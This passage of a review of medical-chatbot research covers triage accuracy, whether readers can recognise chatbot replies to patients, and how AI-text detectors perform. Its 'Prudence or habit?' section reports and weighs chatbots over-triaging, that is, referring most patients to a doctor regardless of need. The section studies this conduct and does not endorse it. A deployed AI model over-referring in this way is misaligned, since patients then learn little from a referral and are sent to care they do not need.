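The emergency figure comes from only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, none of ChatGPT Health's 128 replies advised less urgent care than the patient needed.

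The figure may also depend on how the researchers asked. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six other models in several formats. These are the results for the emergencies:

| Question | Answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | One of four levels, with an explanation | 17% |
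| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | One letter | 21% |

The free-text result depends on how conditional referrals were scored. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free-text replies advised more urgent care on a condition the patient could check or report. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones at once, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. Two language models scored the replies under instructions to consider only the main recommendation, so they often scored this advice as care within 24 to 48 hours. The forum physician's advice about the head injury would probably score badly under the same rule, because without its condition it amounts to advice to stay at home.

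This does not show that the models' advice is sound. A conditional plan only works if the patient carries it out. The models also wrote new replies for each format, so their advice may have changed along with the scoring. When the asthma case included only symptoms, most replies in every format recommended less urgent care than the emergency department, though the physician who audited the study did not think the case was clearly an emergency.

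Ramaswamy and colleagues also found a problem that is hard to attribute to the answer format. ChatGPT Health can show a banner that directs people to a suicide and crisis line. When the message described only the symptoms and history of a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 replies. When the researchers added normal laboratory results, which don't make such a patient safer, the banner appeared in none.

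### Triage by other chatbots

Other systems missed far fewer emergencies. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested 15 chatbots on 112 invented psychiatric cases, using a four-level scale, in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. In *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (2026), physicians checked a symptom assistant's advice in 772 simulated cases.

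In a much smaller study, *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, Psilopatis, Emons and colleagues (2026) invented 20 cases of side effects from cancer treatment and asked three systems, including ChatGPT, whether each patient could stay at home.

| Study | Urgent cases under-triaged | Less urgent cases over-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues, 15 chatbots | 5.5% | 53.8% of routine cases |
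| *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance* | 6.9% | 11.0% |
| Psilopatis and colleagues, ChatGPT | 0 of 12 | 3 of 8 |

Psilopatis and colleagues report that ChatGPT over-triaged three of 20 cases (15%). But 12 of the 20 were already at the most urgent level, where over-triage is impossible, so the rate was 38% among the eight cases it could have over-triaged. ChatGPT under-triaged one case (5%), a patient with uncomplicated diarrhoea for whom it did not specify a check within 24 hours.

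Getting all 12 urgent cases right is encouraging but proves little, because a chatbot that missed one urgent case in five would still have about a 7% chance of getting all 12 right. The researchers also worded the question for a clinician ("How do you consult the patient?"), so the result may not apply to patients who describe their own symptoms.

Two further studies found less over-triage. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), which used respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk cases and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 22%. Each of the three models tested over-triaged in 5% to 7% of all its replies. In *Large language models for late-life depression* (2026), ChatGPT under-triaged in 10.0% of its replies and over-triaged in 7.8%. In both studies, the researchers had listed some second-best triage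 levels as acceptable, which probably explains part of the difference.

### Prudence or habit?

The case for frequent referral is that a chatbot can't examine anyone. ChatGPT Health's results for problems that patients could manage at home support this. It over-triaged the patient in 95.3% of replies when the message gave only symptoms and history, but in 34.4% when the message also included findings such as test results or vital signs. For a 24-year-old with a sore throat, it over-triaged in 13 of 16 replies based on symptoms and history alone, often because the patient might need a strep test, and in none of 16 when the message included a negative strep test. A careful doctor answering by message might well have asked for the same test.

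It's reasonable to accept many unnecessary visits to avoid one missed emergency. The symptom assistant's targets reflected this by allowing up to 30% over-triage but only 5% under-triage of urgent cases. The assistant met the over-triage target but missed the under-triage target.

The argument against referring almost everyone is that patients then learn little from a referral about whether they need a doctor. Suppose 100 people write to a chatbot and ten of them need a doctor soon. If it refers 95 people, including all ten, then 10.5% of those referred need a doctor soon, barely more than the 10% in the whole group. If it refers only 30 people, including all ten, the share rises to 33%.

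The 95% referral rate in *Curbside Chatbots* doesn't by itself show that models refer people regardless of need, because 17 of the 19 cases described disorders that might reasonably need treatment. Ideal replies would also have referred most of these people. The two cases in which treatment was probably unnecessary are a better test. Across all askers, models gave a referral in 64% of replies about everyday stress and 79% of replies about a spouse's death three weeks earlier, compared with an average of 87% for the 17 disorders.

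The referrals were only slightly informative. Replies referred patients about as often for recent bereavement as for adult ADHD, and less often for a first episode of schizophrenia (83%) than for chronic insomnia (91%). When the researchers asked models to rate a list of options for the stress case, doing nothing came first or joint first in 93% of ratings, yet most replies about stress mentioned a professional. Many of these mentions may have been sensible conditional advice, such as to see someone if the stress continued.

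Weilnhammer and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether this caution improves safety. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more, with a correlation of −0.73. But the chatbots were fairly good at ranking cases by urgency, and differed mainly in their cutoffs between urgency levels. When the researchers adjusted those cutoffs for each chatbot, accuracy improved and the chatbots caught just as many emergencies. Some of the over-triage therefore seems not to have improved safety, although the researchers tested the adjustment only on reworded versions of the same cases. Some of it may also not have been an error, since two clinicians rating the same case chose the same level only 63% of the time.

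Safety-netting, clinicians' term for telling patients what to watch for and what to do if it happens, is a more useful measure than whether a reply mentions a doctor. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, safety-netting was complete in 73% of the ChatGPT replies assessed for it, 63% of Gemini's and 50% of those from Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. The same count for doctors' replies would show whether the forum physician's list of warning signs was typical or unusually careful.

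## Whether readers can tell who wrote a reply

On average, ChatGPT's replies to patients are longer and more structured than doctors' replies, and readers usually find them warmer. But a reader can't always use these differences to tell who wrote a single reply, because some doctors write at length and ChatGPT will write briefly when asked. In studies that tested this, readers' accuracy ranged from no better than guessing to almost perfect. Much of this variation seems to come from how the researchers chose and edited the replies.

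### The New York test

Nov, Singh and Mann (2023), in *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, ran one of the earliest tests in January 2023. They took ten non-administrative exchanges between patients and one New York doctor and put the patients' questions to ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5. A representative sample of US adults read the ten questions, five with the doctor's reply and five with ChatGPT's, and said who had written each reply. Participants knew the split was five and five, and they earned $2 for taking part and up to $3 more for correct answers. The researchers dropped anyone who finished in under three minutes, which left 392 people.

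Participants correctly identified 65.5% of ChatGPT's replies and 65.1% of the doctor's, compared with 50% for guessing. The study's design nearly guarantees that the two figures will be close, although Nov and colleagues call their closeness notable. Someone who knows that ChatGPT wrote five of the ten replies will normally label five as ChatGPT's. If three of those labels are right, the other two are on the doctor's replies, so the doctor's remaining three replies are also labelled correctly.

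Accuracy also varied widely between questions. For one question, 49% of participants named the right author, and for another 85.7% did. The study used only ten questions and one doctor, so a different selection could easily have changed the average by several points.

### Cues removed and cues left in

Nov and colleagues removed three useful cues from the replies before showing them to participants. They told ChatGPT to use about as many words as the doctor had, deleted its advice to consult the patient's health care provider, and corrected the doctor's typing errors. If the lengths had not been matched, a participant might have done well just by labelling the longest replies as ChatGPT's. The 65% figure therefore measures how well people recognise ChatGPT without some of its most obvious habits, and they would probably have done better with unedited replies.

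In the published example, a patient with blood sugar in the prediabetic range asked how to lower it. The doctor's reply is about 130 words long, and ChatGPT's is about 150.

The doctor's reply reads like speech. Three of its six sentences end with "as well", one begins "But most importantly is really increasing", and "bread pasta and rice" lacks a comma. It starts with the doctor's main opinion, that "it comes down to weight loss". It ends by mentioning practical help that is available, the federal government's diabetes prevention programme and group classes at the YMCA.

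ChatGPT's reply restates the question, then covers diet, exercise and weight in turn. Three of its sentences use "such as" to introduce a list, and it has no grammatical errors. It ends by recommending a dietitian or nutritionist. The researchers presumably left that in because they deleted only advice to consult the patient's own provider.

A reader could have used any of these cues, but Nov and colleagues don't report asking participants for their reasons. In the example, the doctor's reply is loosely written but specific, while ChatGPT's is tidy and would suit almost any patient with the same problem. This difference may help explain why participants still identified the writer more often than chance when the replies were matched for length.

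In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), lay readers correctly identified whether a doctor or AI had written an answer only about 50% of the time. The researchers found no significant differences between the doctors' and AI's answers in the linguistic features they measured.

### Eye doctors and diabetes staff

There is only weak evidence that medical training helps readers tell who wrote a reply, even though an expert can judge the advice as well as the style.

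*Comparison of Ophthalmologist and Large Language Model Chatbot Responses* (Bernstein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used 200 questions from an online eye care forum. Ophthalmologists had answered them between 2007 and 2016, so ChatGPT can't have written any part of the human replies. Eight other ophthalmologists saw one answer to each question and judged whether an ophthalmologist or an AI had written it. They were right 61.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 45% to 74%.

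The researchers removed doctors' signatures but didn't match the length of the answers. ChatGPT's answers had a median of 129 words, compared with 77.5 for the doctors'. The researchers also told ChatGPT to refer patients to their ophthalmologist when it wasn't highly confident. The reviewers therefore had two cues, length and referrals, that the New York participants mostly lacked. But the researchers also told ChatGPT to be empathetic, to answer as a human and not to reveal that it was an AI, which may have made it harder to recognise.

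The reviewers called about 54% of the chatbot's answers and 32% of the doctors' answers AI-written. These percentages follow from the overall accuracy and from the finding that reviewers labeled the chatbot's answers AI-written 1.72 times as often as the doctors'. The paper's detailed table doesn't match either figure, apparently because its row labels are mixed up.

*ChatGPT- versus human-generated answers to frequently asked questions about diabetes* (Hulman, Dollerup and colleagues, 2023) tested 183 employees of a Danish diabetes centre, more than half of whom had treated patients. For each of ten questions, the employees saw two answers and picked the one they thought ChatGPT had written. The human answers came mostly from a patient association's website, so they were general information rather than replies to a particular person.

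Hulman and colleagues removed more cues than the New York team. They gave ChatGPT three sample answers to imitate and asked for 45 to 65 words. Its answers averaged 70 words, so they shortened seven by cutting a closing recommendation to see a professional and three by cutting an opening repetition of the question. They also corrected four grammatical mistakes. The edited answers averaged 56 words and the human ones 52.

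The employees in the Danish study picked the right answer 59.5% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.0% to 62.0%). Before collecting the data, the researchers had decided that a score below 55% would mean the answers were practically indistinguishable, and the employees scored slightly above that. Choosing between two answers is usually easier than judging one alone, because the reader can compare them, so this result is weaker evidence that readers can tell the difference than the same percentage would have been in the New York study.

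Neither study reports readers' own explanations of how they recognised the author. Hulman and colleagues infer that the language was the main clue. Employees who had used ChatGPT before were right 67.4% of the time, compared with 57.6% for the others. Those who had treated patients scored 61.2%, compared with 57.3% for those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Odd vocabulary may also have helped, since employees did best (74%) on a question where ChatGPT had used the word "libido", which is rare in Danish medical writing. On the hardest question only 38% were right, so most employees thought the human answer was ChatGPT's.

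This inference is plausible, but only 35 employees had used ChatGPT, and they may have differed in other ways, such as being more interested in technology.

A test with short hospital replies found similar average accuracy but a different pattern. In *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI*, 49 primary care clinicians judged 20 replies, half by GPT-3.5 and half by real clinicians. They recognised 73% of GPT-3.5's replies but only 50% of the real ones. They were evidently quick to suspect AI, so the 73% is weaker evidence that they could tell the two apart.

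### Why recognition was almost perfect in Hannover

In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), three doctors assessed replies to 70 questions sent to a drug information centre in Hannover. They identified ChatGPT's replies in 98.6% to 100% of cases, making one mistake in 210 judgements.

ChatGPT's replies had no length limit, and their median length was 186 words, compared with 77 for the physicians' replies. This difference must have helped readers tell them apart, but it can't fully explain how well they did. About a quarter of the physicians' replies had more than 125 words, and about a quarter of ChatGPT's had fewer than 122. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that always picking the longer reply as ChatGPT's would have been right a little over 80% of the time.

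Several other things made the task easier. The doctors saw both replies together. Nearly all the questions came from physicians and concerned complicated drug treatment. ChatGPT was still using GPT-3.5, and its replies contained many more factual errors than the physicians' replies. The researchers entered the questions in German and gave ChatGPT no instructions about style. The three doctors had also co-written the study, and Krichevsky and colleagues acknowledge that these doctors may have known from earlier research that ChatGPT writes longer replies. The study didn't examine which of these cues the doctors used.

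*Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model* (Dennstädt, Schmerder and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence about length. Radiation oncologists judged answers to questions from their own clinical work. Experts wrote some of the answers, and an open medical model instructed to be very brief wrote the others. The experts' answers had a median of about 17 words and the model's about 36. The oncologists correctly identified the source of 78% of the experts' answers and 72% of the model's. They were less likely to recognise an expert's answer as human the longer it was, as we would expect if they treated length as a sign of AI.

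Readers can't always recognize a chatbot's reply by its length, though. For *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions* (2025), Bulla, Scocco and colleagues took questions that viewers had left on a Brazilian YouTube channel about eye disease. Four chatbots and several retina specialists answered in Portuguese, and two other specialists judged who had written each reply.

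| Author | Median words | Replies judged to be AI |
|---|---|---|
| Retina specialists | 47 | 4% |
| Gemini | 98 | 63% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 155 | 73% |
| Claude 3 | 195 | 55% |
| ConsensusGPT | 240 | 90% |

ConsensusGPT, a version of ChatGPT that searches scientific papers, wrote the longest replies, and the judges most often recognised its replies as AI-written. But Claude 3 wrote about four times as much as the specialists, and the judges still mistook 45% of its replies for human ones. Each chatbot's percentage is based on only 40 judgements, so the smaller differences between chatbots may be due to chance.

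Some of the printed replies contain much stronger cues than length. ConsensusGPT cited a study by author and year. One of Gemini's replies, meant for a patient, ended by advising the doctor how to inform "your patients". One specialist asked the viewer to share the channel's videos and signed off with "Hug!" A reader could identify each of these writers as a chatbot or a doctor without knowing anything about retinas. Recognition therefore depends heavily on whether someone edits a chatbot's reply before sending it.

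### Newer models

The clearest results on patients' questions come from tests of models from 2024 or earlier. Tests of newer models have mostly used other kinds of medical writing.

In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts read transcripts of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. They labelled the therapist as AI in 57% of the transcripts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 60% of those from Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, and 51% of those from human therapists. The differences were not statistically significant, and the two experts hardly agreed with each other.

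*Confidence without consensus?* (Hack, Resnik and colleagues, October 2026) covers the newest models. Eight urologists, seven of them still in training, read 60 research abstracts. For each of 15 studies, they saw the original abstract and three that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from the paper's text.

| Author of the abstract | Judged to be AI |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% |
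| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% |
| Human researchers | 37.6% |

The urologists had some ability to tell AI abstracts from human ones. They recognised 49.3% of the AI abstracts and wrongly suspected a smaller share of the human ones. They had some success with GPT-5.5's abstracts, which contained about twice as many numbers as the others, and almost none with Claude's.

Hack and colleagues asked the urologists to explain their guesses, and they mostly mentioned generic wording and a lack of concrete clinical detail. These cues didn't work well here, though they seem sensible and the prediabetes replies differed in much the same way. The urologists were no more accurate when they felt confident, and they agreed with one another no more than expected by chance.

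These results may not apply to replies to patients. An abstract's fixed structure and impersonal tone leave its author little room to sound human, whereas a doctor writing to a patient can ramble, joke or mention the local YMCA.

Studies of mental health advice are more relevant, but their results are mixed. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review, includes a study in which 45 psychologists and psychotherapists couldn't distinguish AI advice from expert advice on questions sent to newspapers. By contrast, participants in the study by Wang and colleagues correctly identified both authors in a pair of replies about 45% to 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing at random for each reply.

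People may also not think of AI unless a researcher mentions it. In *Rethinking Pediatric Asthma Education Through Large Language Model Generation and Simplification*, published in August 2026, 80.6% of people who read expert-written material about childhood asthma identified its source correctly, compared with 7.3% of those who read AI-written material. Readers would produce this pattern if they assumed that experts write health information. Medical professionals were no better than patients' families at identifying the source.

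It is therefore unclear how well patients would recognise a reply from one of the best models of late 2026. Nov and colleagues expected chatbots to become harder to recognise, and the results for therapy transcripts and abstracts suggest they have. But readers have also become more familiar with chatbots. In January 2023, only 19% of the Danish employees had ever used ChatGPT, and those who had were better at recognising it.

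### When few of the replies are AI

In most of these tests, AI wrote at least half of the material. Judging whether AI wrote a message in an ordinary inbox is a different problem, because AI may have written only a small share of the messages there.

Suppose that a language model wrote 100 of 1,000 replies and doctors wrote the other 900. Readers as accurate as the New York participants would correctly call 65.5% of the model's replies AI, or about 66. They would also wrongly call 34.9% of the doctors' replies AI, or about 314. The share of their "AI" verdicts that were right would be:

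66 / (66 + 314) = 0.17

So only about 17% of the replies they called AI would be written by AI. When they called a reply human, they would be right about 94% of the time, hardly better than the 90% they would get by calling every reply human.

The same calculation is possible for the other studies in which readers judged each text separately.

| Study | AI texts called AI | Human texts called AI | "AI" verdicts that are right if AI wrote one text in ten |
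|---|---|---|---|
| Nov and colleagues | 65.5% | 34.9% | 17% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | 54% | 32% | 16% |
| *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI* | 73% | 50% | 14% |
| Dennstädt and colleagues | 72% | 22% | 27% |
| Bulla and colleagues | 70% | 4% | 67% |
| Hack and colleagues | 49% | 38% | 13% |

The third column matters most. The Brazilian retina specialists recognised about as many AI replies as the primary care clinicians did, but they rarely mistook a colleague's reply for a chatbot's, so their "AI" verdicts would be right far more often. A third of those verdicts would still be wrong, and these figures come from only two people.

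Readers who knew that AI replies were rare would probably be slower to call something AI, but this caution would have limited benefit. Under a standard statistical model of such judgements, a New York participant strict enough to mislabel only 5% of doctors' replies would catch about 20% of ChatGPT's, and about 30% of that participant's "AI" verdicts would be right.

Mistaking a doctor's reply for a chatbot's can harm the doctor, since readers rate a reply lower when they believe a chatbot wrote it. Doctors who write long, orderly and polite messages are probably the most likely to be wrongly accused of using one.

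## What detection software measures, and how far it carries over to other models

Readers who try to recognise ChatGPT's replies mostly go by visible features such as length or generic wording. A detector, software that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text, can also use patterns that hardly anyone would notice, such as how often one part of speech follows another. Detectors often do far better than people on texts like the ones they were trained on, but there is much less evidence that they work on current models' replies to patients.

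### How developers build a detector

To build a detector for chatbot-written replies to patients, a hospital's developers would start by collecting pairs, each with a doctor's reply and a chatbot's reply to the same question. Without pairs, the detector might sort replies by topic instead of by author. If most of the doctors' replies were about rashes and most of the chatbot's were about sleep, it could score well just by checking for the word "rash".

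The developers would then set some of the replies aside for a final test and train the detector on the rest. The simplest detectors measure one feature and apply a cutoff, for example by labelling every text below a certain perplexity as AI-written. More elaborate ones measure many features, such as how often each word occurs, and find the combination that best separates the two groups. Developers can also take a neural network that already handles language well, such as BERT or RoBERTa, and train it further on the labelled replies. Because the network learns its own features, it is usually more accurate but harder to explain.

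Finally, the developers test the detector on the replies they set aside. These replies weren't used in training, but they normally come from the same chatbot and doctors as the training texts. A good score therefore doesn't show that the detector would recognise replies from a different chatbot.

Researchers often report the result as an F1 score. This combines precision, the share of flagged texts that AI really wrote, with recall, the share of AI texts that the detector flags. Suppose a test contains 100 replies by ChatGPT and 100 by doctors. The detector flags 90 replies, of which ChatGPT wrote 80 and doctors wrote 10:

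precision = 80 / 90 = 0.89

recall = 80 / 100 = 0.80

F1 = 2 × (0.89 × 0.80) / (0.89 + 0.80) = 0.84

A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. F1 depends on the mix of texts, just as the reliability of readers' verdicts does. If there were 900 doctors' replies instead of 100, and the detector made mistakes at the same rate, F1 would fall to 0.59.

### ChatGPT's medical answers in HC3

*How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Human ChatGPT Comparison Corpus, or HC3, in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. The corpus contains answers by people and by ChatGPT to nearly 40,000 questions in English and Chinese, on subjects such as finance, law and medicine. The 1,248 English medical questions come from MedDialog, the collection of online consultations, so the human answers to those questions are doctors' replies to patients.

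| English medical answers | Doctors | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 93 | 210 |
| Different words across all answers | 11,847 | 7,694 |

ChatGPT wrote more than twice as much as the doctors but used about a third fewer distinct words. Misspellings may account for some of the gap, because each one counts as a new word.

The smaller vocabulary and the New York hospital study's finding that GPT-4's drafts were more varied than clinicians' replies can both be true. That study measured variety within each reply, whereas the HC3 figures cover all the answers together, and a model can vary its wording within a reply and still use much the same words in the next one. The difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may also matter. *Assessing GPT-4’s Performance in Delivering Medical Advice* reports less variety within GPT-4's answers than within human experts' answers, but its simple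 measure gives longer texts lower scores, and GPT-4's answers averaged 190 words against the experts' 139.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues also asked volunteers to browse the answers and describe the differences. ChatGPT typically defined the main concept, worked through the answer step by step and ended with a summary. It kept strictly to the question and wrote formally. People strayed from the subject, joked, used slang and sometimes responded to what the questioner seemed to mean rather than to the literal words.

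The volunteers found ChatGPT less emotional than people, and software that classifies tone gave the same result. The tone results cover the whole corpus, and about 70% of the English questions come from a Reddit section where people ask for simple explanations of all sorts of things. The results therefore don't contradict the finding that ChatGPT's replies to patients seem warmer than doctors'. The researchers also warn that a word like "sorry" can make the software classify a sentence as negative.

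In a small test that showed volunteers one answer at a time, those who often used ChatGPT recognised 97% of its English medical answers, and those who had never heard of it recognised 50%. When the experienced group picked the more helpful of two answers, they chose ChatGPT's for only 23% of the medical questions, compared with 57% across all English subjects. Guo, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the volunteers liked the doctors' more direct answers, but clinicians in the r/AskDocs study usually preferred ChatGPT's reply. The test used only about 30 medical questions and a handful of volunteers, so the exact percentages aren't reliable.

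The researchers then trained detectors on the corpus. One was a version of RoBERTa. Another used GPT-2, an older language model, to predict each word of an answer, and counted how often the actual word was among its top 10, 100 or 1,000 guesses. These are the F1 scores for recognising ChatGPT's English medical answers:

| Detector | Whole answers | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 99.6% | 80.5% |
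| Word ranks from GPT-2 | 98.0% | 61.7% |

These detectors worked even though the researchers had removed sentences with obvious giveaways, such as "AI assistant" and "I'm sorry to hear that", before training them.

Single sentences were much harder to classify, partly because the detectors had trained on whole answers. Across all English subjects, RoBERTa's overall F1 on single sentences rose from 87% to 98% when it trained on sentences instead. Giving it the question along with the answer raised the score to 96% even when it trained on whole answers. Including the question could be useful in a hospital, where the patient's message is always available.

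Detectors' scores on medical text are high, but the doctors' answers all came from a source with its own conventions. Physicians on iCliniq, for example, often begin with a greeting. A detector could learn to treat such habits as signs of a human author and then do worse on replies from a hospital portal.

### Abstracts and radiology reports

Liao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Differentiating ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Medical Texts*, reported F1 scores above 95% for detecting ChatGPT's writing, but they tested medical abstracts and radiology reports, not replies to patients. For each type, they used 2,200 texts written by people and 8,800 written by ChatGPT. To produce the ChatGPT texts, they gave it one medical text as an example and had it continue another.

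ChatGPT's texts had lower perplexity, meaning their wording was more predictable. The researchers calculated perplexity with BioGPT, a language model trained on biomedical text. ChatGPT also used a smaller vocabulary. Its abstracts contained 15,782 different words, compared with 22,889 in the human ones, even though there were four times as many ChatGPT abstracts. In both sets, numbers made up about twice as large a share of the human texts as of ChatGPT's, which fits the researchers' view that doctors write more specifically, for example by giving the size of a tumour.

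They tested four detectors:

| Detector | F1, abstracts | F1, radiology reports |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity cutoff | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| One decision tree, using words | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Many decision trees, using words | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| BERT | 0.98 | 0.96 |

A decision tree sorts texts with a series of simple questions, such as whether a certain word occurs often. Low perplexity, or predictable wording, was a real but fairly weak clue, especially for radiology reports. Many human reports must have been about as predictable as ChatGPT's, which isn't surprising, since they describe normal findings in standard phrases.

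These scores may not apply to patient messages, because the most useful words for detection differed between the two kinds of text tested. For abstracts, they included "outcomes", "further", "findings" and "highlights". For radiology reports, they included "impression", "acute" and even "the". A reply about a cough is unlikely to contain "highlights", so a detector that relies on that word would be of little use. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two kinds of text, both in English, and that ChatGPT was the only model they tested.

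### Patterns that readers miss

Software can tell human and AI texts apart even when readers can't. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* (Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 human-written public comments on Japanese government policy with 350 that seven models wrote in December 2024, 50 from each. The models included GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 and Gemini.

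The researchers used stylometry, the statistical study of writing style. They counted function words, such as particles and conjunctions, along with pairs of neighbouring parts of speech and patterns within phrases. These features depend much less on a text's subject than its nouns and verbs do. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, classified 449 of the 450 comments correctly (99.8%) and mislabelled one human comment as AI.

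The researchers also showed 403 people eight of the texts, one from each model and one by a person. Only 45% thought a person had written the human comment, while 59% thought a person had written o1's. Participants were more confident in their judgements of o1's text than of GPT-4o's. With one text per author, these percentages partly reflect which texts the researchers chose.

The study is good evidence that texts can differ consistently in ways readers don't notice. It is weaker evidence about new models, because the researchers tested the random forest on each comment after training it on all the others. For each comment by Claude, the training data included 49 others by Claude. The study is also weaker evidence about replies to patients, because public comments are longer and more formal than most of those replies.

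In *The detectability paradox*, Rouhizadeh, Sandralegar and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between people and software with medical reports in English and French. Nine doctors and medical students correctly judged whether a person or AI had written a report 60% of the time, compared with 98% for a trained classifier. But the AI reports used to train and test the classifier all came from Phi-4, a fairly small open model from Microsoft. The reports in the collection averaged about 750 tokens (words or pieces of words), many times the length of a typical portal reply.

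### Short replies, medical language and newer models

Clinicians' portal replies are usually longer than the single sentences in HC3 but much shorter than most of the texts in the other studies, so a hospital detector has less evidence to work with.

Some detectors don't need labelled examples. They measure how predictable a text is to existing language models, on the assumption that machine-written text is more predictable than human text. Chen, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *DivScore* that this assumption can fail in medicine, where a doctor's wording and a machine's may be equally hard for a general language model to predict.

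They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen AI text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Here are the results for two widely used detectors on text from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers:

| Model that wrote the text | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.88 |
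| o3-mini | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Fast-DetectGPT separated DeepSeek-V3's text from human text almost perfectly but did much worse with DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company. A detector with a high AUROC can also miss most AI text when false alarms must be rare. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.95 on GPT-4o's PubMed texts, but if it could wrongly flag only one human text in 1,000, it would catch about 5% of them. On clinical notes, it would catch 68%.

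Adapting a detector to medicine seems to help. DivScore, the researchers' own detector, compares a general language model's predictions with those of a version trained on medical questions and answers. It scored at least 0.998 on PubMed text and clinical notes from all four models. The researchers didn't test it on replies to patients.

Edited drafts are even harder to detect, since part of the wording is the clinician's. According to *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), AI rewrites of human text are difficult to detect because they keep its content and lose many of the differences that make ChatGPT's own answers easy to recognise. In *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), which covers Chinese texts, one trained detector had an AUROC of 0.65 when a model had lightly polished a person's writing. But the same detector scored only 0.69 to 0.74 on text that models generated from prompts, so mixed authorship doesn't fully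 explain its poor performance.

Transfer is how well a detector works outside its training conditions. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) sets out three ways to test it. Researchers can train a detector on answers written with one kind of prompt and test it on answers written with others. They can also keep the prompt and change the model, or keep the model and change the kind of text, for example from abstracts to answers. A detector for patient replies would need to pass all three tests, because hospitals change their prompts, vendors update their models, and messages about refills read differently from messages about chest pain.

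Detectors often fail on texts unlike those they were trained on. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), detectors trained and tested on the same collection were nearly as accurate as the best available, but they did substantially worse with a new subject or a new language model. Detectors based on decision trees were the most accurate on texts like their training data, while simpler linear detectors were more consistent on other texts. The study concludes that many detectors learn the style of a particular dataset rather than stable signs of machine writing.

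New versions of a model can have the same effect. *WaveDetect* (2026) includes tests on successive versions of several models. A detector based on RoBERTa had an average AUROC of 0.69 for GPT-4, 0.62 for GPT-4o and 0.31 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. A score of 0.31 is worse than guessing, since the detector usually rated the human text as more machine-like than the model's. Binoculars was steadier, averaging between 0.80 and 0.84 for these models.

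Changing the prompt can affect detection accuracy even when the model stays the same. In earlier work on public comments by Zaitsu and colleagues, accuracy fell to about 90% when ChatGPT had been given an example to work from. ChatGPT's answers in HC3 came mostly from plain questions, whereas hospital drafts come from vendors' own prompts. The HC3 paper warns that special prompts could make its conclusions untenable.

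### Models no longer share one style

Current models write very differently from one another even when they answer the same patient, which makes it harder to carry a detector over from one model to another. In *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026) asked three models about 67 real cases of unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that may or may not need treatment. In the part of the study on style, they wrote each case in the patient's voice and ended with a fear, either of treatment or of leaving the aneurysm untreated. Each model answered each message five times.

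In the table, the figure before the slash is for patients afraid of treatment, and the figure after it is for patients afraid of going without treatment.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average words | 97 / 99 | 241 / 239 | 113 / 125 |
| Replies with empathy | 0.3% / 0.6% | 56% / 55% | 43% / 85% |
| Replies with a disclaimer | 0% / 0.6% | 93% / 96% | 28% / 49% |
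| Hedges per 100 words | 1.35 / 1.03 | 1.68 / 1.55 | 0.89 / 0.73 |
| Recommendation in the first 50 characters | 55% / 52% | 10% / 10% | 30% / 5% |

The researchers counted these features by searching for listed phrases, so the disclaimer count may include more than statements that the writer is an AI or isn't a doctor. Even so, the models differed widely. GPT-5.4 usually gave a short answer without expressing sympathy, while Claude wrote more than twice as much and nearly always included a disclaimer.

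A detector trained on ChatGPT's 2022 replies would probably perform poorly on GPT-5.4's replies in this test. Sympathetic openings were one sign of the older model, but GPT-5.4 never used them here. Its replies were also about as long as the doctors' answers in HC3, which averaged 93 words. Length and sympathy are therefore unreliable signs of ChatGPT. These results don't show that GPT-5.4 now writes like a doctor, because the questions were very different from those in HC3 and the study had no doctors' replies for comparison.

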